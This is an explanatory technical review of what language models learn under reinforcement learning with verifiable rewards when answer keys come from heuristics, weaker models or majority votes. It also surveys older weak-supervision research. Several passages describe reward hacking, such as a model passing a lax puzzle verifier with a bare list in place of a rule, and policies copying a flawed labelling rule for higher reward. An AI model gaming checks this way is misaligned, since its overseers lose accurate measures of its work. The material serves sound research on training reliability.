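# What a policy learns when its reward comes from an answer key written by a heuristic or a weaker model

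## How an answer key becomes a reward, and what a policy could learn from a flawed one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, the program compares each attempt with a stored answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that match. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models.

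The stored answers form the answer key. If an expert wrote the key carefully, an answer that matches it is correct. But many keys are made with less effort, using a rule, a weaker model, or a vote among the model's own attempts. These keys contain mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. A model trained against such a key may still learn the subject, or it may learn to reproduce the pattern of mistakes.

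### From a prompt to an update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. It used about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 grade-school word problems, 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that code can test. For a word problem, the model writes out its working and a program extracts the final number. The response gets a fixed reward if that number equals the stored answer, and nothing otherwise.

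The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x. A rollout is one response that the policy produces during training. The labeller is whatever wrote the answer key, and the checker, V, is the program (sometimes another model) that decides whether a rollout matches the stored answer, k. The reward is r = V(x, y, k), which is usually 0 or 1.

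A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other attempts did. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now the common algorithm for RLVR, therefore takes a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then raises the probability of every token in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Many set-ups also keep the model close to a reference copy by subtracting a penalty based on KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

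If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group receives a 1, the formula simplifies to an advantage of √((1−p)/p) for each of those rollouts and −√(p/(1−p)) for each of the others. In a group of eight, a single success gets +2.65, while seven successes get +0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts get the same reward. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question on that pass.

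No step in this loop checks whether the answer key is correct. *DeepSeekMath* noted that current algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, and found this worrying because even PRM800K, a dataset carefully labelled by trained annotators, had about 20% of its labels wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies any response the checker accepts, including wrong ones.

### Ways to write a key without an expert

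An extraction rule takes the answer from a text that already contains it, for instance by copying the last number in a worked solution, and it fails when the text has an unusual layout. A labelling rule computes an answer from surface features of the question, such as whether it contains a keyword. A weaker model can write the key, but the key will then contain that model's misconceptions. The developer can also sample the policy itself many times on each question and store the most frequent answer. For programming tasks, a model can write the tests, but a program that passes them may still fail on inputs they don't cover.

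These labellers differ in how a policy could reproduce their mistakes. A labelling rule uses only the question, so a policy given the same question can apply the same rule. An extraction rule uses a worked solution that the policy never receives, so its mistakes may look arbitrary from the question alone. A majority vote summarizes the answers the policy already gives, so the policy can reproduce it without learning anything new.

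### Errors in the key and errors in the checker

A reward can be wrong because the stored answer is wrong or because the checker compares the policy's answer with it incorrectly. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) calls these annotation errors and verifier errors. This report calls them key errors and checker errors.

An error in the answer key depends only on the question, so rephrasing a rollout doesn't change it. The error is in place before training starts, except when a method recomputes majority-vote keys during training. A checker error can also depend on the response. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "1/2" when the key holds "0.5", so a policy can avoid the error by writing decimals. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8%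 and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewrites.

Checker errors can also favour the policy. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must state a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". Their basic checker tested only whether the output gave each listed train its right direction, so a bare list of the eastbound trains could pass without any rule, even though the answer key was correct. A stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the output, which makes a list fail but doesn't affect a real rule. They trained two copies of one model with the same pipeline, using a different checker for each. With the basic checker, a gap opened partway through training between the model's reward and what the stricter checker would have given. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near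 zero.

A wrong reward, whatever its source, is either a false positive, which rewards a wrong response, or a false negative, which withholds the reward from a right one. A single error in the answer key causes both, because every rollout with the right answer fails and every rollout that matches the wrong stored answer passes.

Errors can also be random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given whether the response is truly correct, the error is independent of the question and the response. The standard model flips each reward with a fixed probability, such as one in ten. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the response, so its frequency can change during training as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

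Random errors have simple arithmetic. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. A wrong response then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so right responses still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In Gupta and Joshi's theoretical analysis, the speed of learning is proportional to J while J is positive, and the policy shifts toward wrong responses when J is negative.

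When an answer key has a wrong entry, every rollout on that question is graded against the same wrong answer, on every pass through the data. A key with 20% wrong entries therefore differs from random noise at that rate, even if the errors are typing slips scattered at random over the questions. If a rule produced the errors, they also resemble one another across questions, which gives the policy a general pattern to learn.

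### An invented example

In this made-up example, a developer wants a model to read invoices and report the amount due. Nobody has time to label the invoices, so the developer uses a rule that takes the largest number on the page as the answer. That number is the amount due on 80% of the invoices. The other 20% contain a larger number, such as a credit limit.

A policy that does the task perfectly earns an average reward of 0.8, because its answers don't match the key on invoices where the rule fails. A policy that ignores the meaning of the page and reports the largest number earns 1.0, although its true accuracy is only 0.8. The two policies give the same answer on four invoices out of five, so the reward favours the rule only on the remaining fifth. These are the discriminating items, the questions on which the labeller's rule and the truth disagree.

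Take one of them. The amount due is 340, the credit limit is 2,000, and the key therefore holds 2,000. The policy produces eight rollouts: three answer 340, four answer 2,000 and one answers 310, the subtotal before tax. Four rewards of 1 and four of 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives:

| Rollouts | Answer | Reward from this key | Advantage | Advantage with a correct key |
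|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 340 (correct) | 0 | −1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | 2,000 (matches the key) | 1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 310 (neither) | 0 | −1 | −0.77 |

The exact size of the advantage depends on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The table divides by G, as does *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Dividing by G − 1 would give ±0.94 instead of ±1. The convention does not change the signs, which are what matter here. The three correct rollouts are pushed down as much as the careless one.

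The example also shows how an average error rate can mislead. On this invoice the false-negative rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is 4/5, so J is −0.8 and the policy learns to favour wrong answers over the right one. Suppose that a fifth of the invoices had wrong keys like this one, the rest were keyed correctly, and the policy produced three right and five wrong rollouts on every invoice. Over the whole dataset, the false-negative rate would be 0.20, the false-positive rate would be 0.16, and J would be 0.64. Someone who assumed the errors were random would expect the policy to improve somewhat more slowly, and would miss that one invoice in five consistently pushes it away from the right behaviour.

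### Four possible outcomes

What could the policy end up doing? The cases in the rest of this reference fall under four headings, which the invoices can illustrate.

| Outcome | Behaviour on an invoice | Reward on the training invoices | True accuracy on new invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Reports the amount due | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The labeller's rule | Reports the largest number | 1.0 | 0.8 |
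| Amplified prior habits | Gives, more often than before, the kind of answer it already favoured | Depends on how often habit and key agree | Depends on how often habit and truth agree |
| Memorised answers | Recalls the stored answer for each training invoice | 1.0 | Roughly that of the starting model |

A real run can mix these pure types or move from one to another. For example, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training with majority-vote keys led to a short improvement and then a rapid decline, as wrong votes reinforced the beliefs that had produced them.

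On new invoices with an answer key written by the same rule, the policy that memorised the old answers would earn less reward. The policy that copies the rule would score 1.0 again, higher than the policy that does the task. Telling those two apart requires invoices that the rule gets wrong, graded against the correct answers.

### Why the highest reward does not settle the matter

There are several reasons to doubt that training finds whatever behavior earns the most reward. If it did, the policy in the example would not learn the task.

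*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when a reward is either 0 or 1 and several responses pass, infinitely many policies reach the top score. A policy that always repeats one passing response scores as well as one that spreads over all of them. A small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the starting model with its failing responses removed. In the paper's toy example, the starting model gives five responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The favoured policy keeps those three in their old proportions, at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

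That is the ideal solution, but Dymetman argues that a real network usually cannot represent it exactly and tends to collapse onto a few passing responses when the penalty is very weak. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning moved models less far from their starting point than supervised fine-tuning did for the same gain on the new task, even with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They attribute this to the algorithm learning only from responses the model already produces with some frequency. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns the spread over passing responses and the second compares two training methods. In both accounts, the starting model affects where training ends.

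Closeness to the starting policy also fails to separate all four outcomes. A policy that copies the rule and one that has memorised the key can give identical answers with identical probabilities on the training invoices. When they do, nothing computed from those answers can distinguish them. They can differ only on new invoices, where their answers depend on how the network generalises.

Training may also stop well short of the maximum. If the policy already reads invoices well and answers 2,000 only once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain that answer about 8% of the time, and the wrong entry will have no effect the other 92% of the time. A wrong entry that the policy can never produce has no effect at all. Meanwhile, the correctly keyed questions keep training the same parameters to do the task. Yang and colleagues saw this in a run with half the keys wrong. Accuracy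 on the wrongly keyed questions at first rose about as fast as on the others and only later fell behind, so stopping early would have produced a different policy.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the starting model matters. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 questions and replaced a share of the correct answers in the key with the wrong answers the model itself gave most often. Qwen models, which have had heavy mathematical pretraining, kept their gains on mathematics and science tests with up to 70% of the key wrong, while Llama models did worse from 50%. Yet on mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every level of corruption, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorising. The comparison between families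 is imperfect because each model had its own selection of questions and its own mistakes in the key.

In a second experiment, within one model family, Rahman and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. After this training, RLVR with 70% of the keys wrong improved the model's results on held-out tests. The standard instruction-tuned version, trained with the same algorithm and share of wrong keys, stayed flat or got worse.

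## Labelling rules and annotator habits in supervised learning

Researchers studied what models learn from flawed labels long before RLVR existed. They mostly worked with supervised learning, where training directly raises the probability of each training item's label. A wrong label therefore changes a supervised model even if the model would never have given that answer, whereas an RLVR policy can be rewarded for matching a wrong answer in the key only after it produces that answer.

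The older experiments used small classifiers, and their accuracy figures are out of date. Their designs are still useful because they can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has learned the labeller's habits.

### Programs that vote on a label

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed that experts write short programs, called labelling functions, instead of labelling items by hand. A labelling function takes an item and either returns a label or abstains. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned the idea into a working system. One task was to decide whether a passage of biomedical text states that a certain chemical causes a certain disease. A simple labelling function for this task looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns true if the chemical comes first, returns false if the disease comes first, and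 abstains if the word is missing. Another function looks up the pair in a toxicology database.

The labels from a single function would contain one pattern of mistakes, with nothing to check it against. When several functions vote, some votes conflict, and a statistical model called a label model uses the agreements and disagreements to estimate each function's accuracy without any true labels. It then combines the votes on each item into a probability, giving more weight to functions with higher estimated accuracy.

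These probabilities become the training labels for a second model, called the end model, which is usually a neural network. If the label model gives an item a 0.8 probability of being true, the training loss counts "true" with weight 0.8 and "false" with weight 0.2.

The end model reads the text and doesn't receive the votes as input, so it can pick up cues that no labelling function uses. In an example Ratner and colleagues give from the chemical task, all 33 labelling functions abstained on the pair in "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," but the trained network correctly marked it as causation. On four open-source datasets, Snorkel's results were on average within 3.6% of those from large hand-labelled training sets. These networks therefore learned at least some of the task, not just the rules.

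The theory behind the method shows when to expect this. The guarantee in *Data Programming* assumes, among other things, that once the votes on an item are known, the features the end model uses carry no further information about the true label. This means the mistakes that remain after voting must not correlate with anything the end model can detect. The invoice rule from the previous section breaks this condition. When the words "credit limit" appear on the page, the largest number is probably wrong, and the end model can detect those words.

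### How agreement reveals accuracy

With three labellers, a short calculation can estimate accuracy without a single known correct answer. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this calculation as the basis for a fast label model, FlyingSquid.

Each labeller i votes vᵢ = +1 or −1 on every item, and the unknown true label Y is also +1 or −1. The product vᵢY is +1 if the labeller is right and −1 if it is wrong, and its average is aᵢ. A labeller with accuracy p has aᵢ = 2p − 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and coin-flipping gives 0.

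Nobody can compute aᵢ directly, because Y is unknown. But the product of two votes doesn't require Y. Let E₁₂ be the average of v₁v₂ over all items. Since Y² = 1,

$$E_{12} = \mathbb{E}[v_1 v_2] = \mathbb{E}[(v_1Y)(v_2Y)] = a_1 a_2$$

The last step needs the two labellers to err independently, so that a mistake by labeller 1 gives no hint about whether labeller 2 is also wrong. This holds if their votes are independent once the true label is fixed and each labeller is equally accurate on both classes. The same argument gives E₁₃ = a₁a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only a₁:

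$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

The square root leaves the sign open, and Fu and colleagues settle it by assuming that the labellers are, on average, better than chance.

If the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the averages are E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.32 and E₂₃ = 0.24. These three averages are enough to compute a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

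### When two labellers share a shortcut

Now let labellers 2 and 3 rely on the same keyword. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but their mistakes coincide more often: both are wrong on 15% of items, where independent errors would give 6%. Their votes now agree on 80% of items instead of 62%, which raises E₂₃ from 0.24 to 0.6. Nothing changes for labeller 1. The formula now gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.6) ≈ 0.51, and the estimates go badly wrong:

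| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if errors are independent | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if 2 and 3 share a shortcut | 75% | 97% | 82% |

Labeller 1, the most accurate, now has the lowest estimated accuracy, and this error affects the combined labels. A label model that assumes independence weights each vote by the log-odds of the estimated accuracy, ln(p/(1−p)), which here gives about 1.1, 3.6 and 1.5. Labeller 2 outweighs the other two together, so the combined label always matches labeller 2's vote and is right 80% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and labeller 1 alone 90%. When labellers 2 and 3 outvote labeller 1, the label model gives their answer a probability of about 98% (assuming that the two classes are equally common), but that answer is correct only about a third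 of the time.

More items with votes from the same three labellers would not help because, with balanced classes and equal accuracy on both, three independent labellers with accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82% would produce exactly the same pattern of votes. A few true labels would help a great deal. If the estimate is right, labeller 2 should make one or two mistakes on 50 correctly labelled items, but it will make about ten.

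Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten labelling functions. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten err independently estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the five good ones are 50% accurate.

With more than three labellers, different triplets may give contradictory estimates, a sign that some labellers share errors. Snorkel looks for pairs of labelling functions whose votes depend on each other and includes those dependencies in its model. In one test, the developers pooled 125 functions that participants in a user study had written for a single task, many of them probably redundant. Modelling the dependencies gave an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 56.6, against 50.0 for the best participant's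 functions alone. The search needs a threshold for dependency strength, and on another task performance fell when a low threshold let in too many pairs.

### How much the true labels were contributing

Systems described as working without true labels tend to use some. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) examined what those labels contribute. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on eight text datasets labelled by rules, using five training methods that ranged from simple fine-tuning to elaborate schemes for resisting label noise. Published versions of these methods used correctly labelled validation items to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

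With correct validation labels, all five methods produced models more accurate than the rules. When the same rules labelled the validation items, the models barely beat the rules, and choosing settings this way was no better than choosing them at random. This makes sense because a model that copies the rules scores highest on a validation set labelled by them.

Zhu and colleagues then trained directly on the correct labels instead of saving them for validation. On most datasets, training on ten correct labels per class matched or beat one of the best methods for learning from rules. Combining rules and correct labels worked better when correct labels were very scarce. But with 50 correct labels per class, training on the rules first added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

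Their most useful experiment for understanding RLVR tracked a model's accuracy during training on rule-made labels. They scored its answers to the same test items against both the correct labels and the labels the rules would give. A RoBERTa model with full pretraining at first agreed more with the correct labels, but drifted towards the rules with further training. Versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words learned the rules' labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to outperform the rules at any point. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in RLVR, where accuracy on wrongly keyed questions rose before it fell behind. Pretraining seems to make the task easier to learn than the shortcut, at least at first, but continued training on the shortcut's labels can still teach the model the shortcut.

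Further training on correct labels can then correct what a model learned from the rules, but some labels help more than others. Zhu and colleagues took models trained on the rules, trained them further on a few correct labels, and varied how often those labels agreed with the rules. The benefit fell sharply once more than 70% agreed. The best mix had about half in agreement, but using only items on which the rules were wrong also worked well on most datasets. A random sample may contain few of these discriminating items. If a rule is right 90% of the time, 50 random items will contain about five.

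Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the old benchmarks were too easy. They reproduced the critique on those benchmarks, finding that on four of six, ordinary training needed fewer than 200 correct labels to catch up with a combination of rules and correct labels. They then built harder tasks, with more classes, rarer classes or specialist content. For sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, ordinary training needed more than 1,000 correct labels to catch up. On an existing dataset of chemical and protein relations, rewriting some of the rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience raised that number from about 800 to about 1,600.

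The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that some correct labels are necessary in practice, and how many it takes before the rules stop being worthwhile depends on how hard the task is and how good the rules are. Both papers use models related to BERT, a small language model from 2018. A developer today can ask a large language model for the labels instead, which raises the separate problem of using a model as a labeller.

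Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of combining the votes and found little advantage in using label models. A plain majority vote was among the best methods throughout, while FlyingSquid, which uses the three-labeller formula, was usually the worst of the four they compared. On a task of finding unfair clauses in terms of service, with 200 correct labels available, majority voting led to an F1 score of 0.58 and FlyingSquid to 0.35, about the same as ignoring the rules. The comparison doesn't show whether shared errors caused FlyingSquid's low score. The task also has nine classes, with over 90% of items in one of them, which may cause separate problems.

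### From rules to weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same statistics to current language models. Its system, Weaver, replaces labelling functions with verifiers, which are language models that judge whether a response is correct and reward models that score it. Weaver labels a question paired with one response, so its mistakes are checker errors, not errors in an answer key.

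The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a simple average gives too little weight to the good ones. Weights fitted to a full set of true labels beat the simple average by up to 11.2 points, but when the researchers fitted them to only 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average. Weaver instead uses that 1%, often just five to ten questions, for the easier task of estimating general quantities such as the share of responses that are correct. It converts every verifier's score to a yes or no, discards low-quality verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree, assuming their errors are independent.

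In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B gave 100 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and each method had to pick one response. The averages were:

| Method of choosing a response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first response | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver, with 33 verifiers | 87.7% |
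| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

So the method can work very well even though its central assumption is surely false. Language models train on overlapping text, so they should often accept the same wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped by up to 8.5% over the best single verifier, but that each further verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

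Other recent work finds more severe dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried only as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges, and the best single judge did better than the panel's vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) traces this dependence to shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts, and models it explicitly. *FUSE* (2026), another method for combining verifiers without labels, notes that the earlier methods it builds on all assumed that verifiers were independent given the truth. The shared shortcut in the three-labeller example is therefore close to normal for language-model judges.

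Using verdicts to pick a good response is also easier than training on them. *Beyond Strict Verification*, a Stanford course project by Saad-Falcon and Juravsky, compressed Weaver's verdicts into a small verifier and used it to make training data for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The project paired high-scoring with low-scoring responses on 372 mathematics problems, then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response in each pair over the other. Neither of the two training runs beat the original model.

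Checking the pairs against the true answers suggested a reason. In the more successful run, 14% of the pairs favoured a correct response over a wrong one and 8% did the reverse. In the remaining 78%, both responses were right or both were wrong, so those pairs could teach the model nothing about correctness. More than a third of the pairs that could teach it something favoured the wrong response. The experiment used one small model and a few hundred problems, which is too little to settle whether the approach can work, and Saad-Falcon and Juravsky suspect that a larger run might overcome the noise.

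### Habits that leave every label correct

A model can learn a labeller's habits even if every label is correct. The standard example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type.

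People who write thousands of sentences tend to fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a cause. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have started with the instructions for SNLI, which included an example that turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" in the neutral sentence.

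To measure how much these habits reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it couldn't do the task. On SNLI it still chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%. This test is called a partial-input baseline. Because the classifier doesn't see a part of the input that the task requires, any accuracy above guessing must come from something other than doing the task.

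The baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that full models use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore trained three leading models of the time on complete items and compared their accuracy on "easy" test items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the other two showed similar gaps.

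They concluded that the models relied heavily on the workers' habits. The gap suggests this but may overstate the reliance, since the hard items may also be harder for a reader who ignores the habits. The models' 72.7% on three-way questions is also far above guessing, so they had learned some of the task as well as the shortcut.

In the invoice key, the items that distinguished the rule from the task had wrong answers, so training rewarded the rule over the task. In SNLI, by contrast, items are labelled correctly even where the workers' habits point to the wrong label, so a model that did the task perfectly would get a better training score than any model that relied on the hypothesis alone. The models still learned part of the shortcut, so a perfect key does not guarantee that a model learns the task. They presumably picked up the shortcut because a negation is easier to detect than a relation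 between two sentences.

Removing the easy items from the training data can create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues explain that if all contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so a model can learn to treat it as evidence against contradiction. The easy items also teach real facts, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggested balancing the annotators' habits across labels instead, and released their hard test sets so that others could report results on them.

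### Learning to recognise the annotator

Many workers shared the habits found in SNLI. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for the habits of individual workers. They studied three datasets in which crowd workers had written the questions or sentences: MultiNLI (MNLI), with 380 workers, and two smaller multiple-choice sets, OpenBookQA with 84 and CommonsenseQA with 132. A few workers had written most of each smaller set. All experiments used BERT.

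In one experiment, each item included an added identifier for the worker. This should not improve accuracy if the worker's identity is irrelevant, but accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Chance could explain the gain on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.12).

Models don't normally get an identifier for the worker who wrote an example, so Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to guess the worker from the text. For the five most productive workers on CommonsenseQA, F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The score was 0.8 for the most productive worker on OpenBookQA, who wrote 24% of the items. On MNLI, which has many more items and workers, the scores stayed below 0.5.

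The last test measured how well a model handled items from workers whose work was not in its training data. It used five groups of five less productive OpenBookQA workers, and each group's items were held out in turn. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on all five groups than on random samples of the same size, though the individual figures are rough because each group had only about 40 to 130 items. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups.

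A fall in accuracy on held-out workers' questions could also mean that those workers wrote harder questions. To test this with the most productive workers, Geva and colleagues held out one worker's items, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set without changing the set's total size. If the questions were only harder, a few examples from that worker should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the worker's remaining items rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI it hardly moved, so difficulty is the better explanation there.

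Geva and colleagues recommended that training and test items come from different annotators. If the same annotators produce both, a model gets credit for learning their habits. The same problem arises when one person, rule or model labels both sets. The later discussion of auditing applies this split and the partial-input baseline to RLVR keys.

### X-ray labels taken from written reports

In the next example, from medical imaging, the model can't read the text that shaped the labeller's behaviour, as it could in the earlier examples. *CheXpert* (2019) is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Its developers wrote a program to extract the labels from the radiologists' written reports instead of asking experts to label every image. According to *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for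 Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), the program searches the summary section of each report for phrases on a list that radiologists drew up, then marks each mention as positive, negative or uncertain.

Suppose the program misses an unusually phrased negation and records fluid where the report rules it out. An image model trained on this label receives only the X-ray, so it cannot learn to predict fluid when the report uses that phrasing.

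If the program's mistakes have nothing to do with how the image looks, once the true finding is fixed, the image model faces what amounts to random error. Let p be the probability that a finding is present, given the image, and let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ now be the program's false-positive and false-negative rates. The probability of a positive label, given the image, is then

$$q = (1-\rho^-)\,p + \rho^+(1-p) = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$$

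The factor in front of p is the quantity J from the previous section. A model that fits the labels well will learn q instead of p. With ρ⁺ = 0.05 and ρ⁻ = 0.15, it predicts 77% for an image with a 90% chance of showing fluid, and 13% for one with a 10% chance. These probabilities are wrong, but images with a higher p still get a higher q, so the model can rank patients correctly. The correct labels on thousands of similar images outweigh the occasional misread report.

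This protection has limits. A large network can still memorise the wrong labels of individual training images. The cause of a mistake may also leave a trace in the image. Suppose one hospital uses a report template that the program misreads, and its scanner prints a distinctive mark in the corner of each X-ray. The image model could learn to associate the mark with the wrong label, and it would then repeat the mistake on new images from that hospital.

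The uncertain labels are a likely place for such a link, since radiologists have more reason to hedge when an image is ambiguous. The way a developer treats these labels therefore affects what the model learns about faint findings. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) lists five treatments from the original work, including dropping the uncertain cases and training a model on the certain cases to label the rest. In *CheXpert*, no single treatment was best for every condition.

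The developers could find this out because they used radiologists' labels for evaluation instead of the program's. Three radiologists labelled 200 studies for validation, and the consensus of five radiologists was used to label a test set of 500. Rereading the reports would have caught only the program's reading mistakes. A report can also omit a finding visible in the image, or mention one that the radiologist knew from the patient's history, and then even a perfect reading of the text gives the image a misleading label. Labels that experts assign from the images can expose both kinds of mistake.

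## A weak model supervising GPT-4

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on labels produced by much smaller ones, then measured how much the larger models copied the smaller models' mistakes. The small models stood in for people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained three models for each task. It first fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels alone. Finally, a fresh copy of the larger model was fine-tuned on correct labels to measure how well it could do. All the language models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained on text before the experiment. The largest took about ten million times as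 much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

### How much of the gap the student closes

Burns and colleagues report their results as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

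In one of their side experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a newer vision model trained on unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2% accuracy after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so the PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 41.5%.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. A smaller DINO model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so it recovered 57.8% of a much narrower gap. PGR also measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not over what the student could do before training, so it can be positive even if the weak labels made the student worse.

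### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions. In chess, the student had to give the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. With ordinary fine-tuning, the results were:

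| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, though by very different margins. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on language tasks, but less on chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

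What the students already knew probably explains much of their performance on the language tasks. When Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models often did about as well as after fine-tuning. For such a model, the weak labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. The researchers also warn that pretraining text probably contained similar questions, which could make these abilities unusually easy to bring out.

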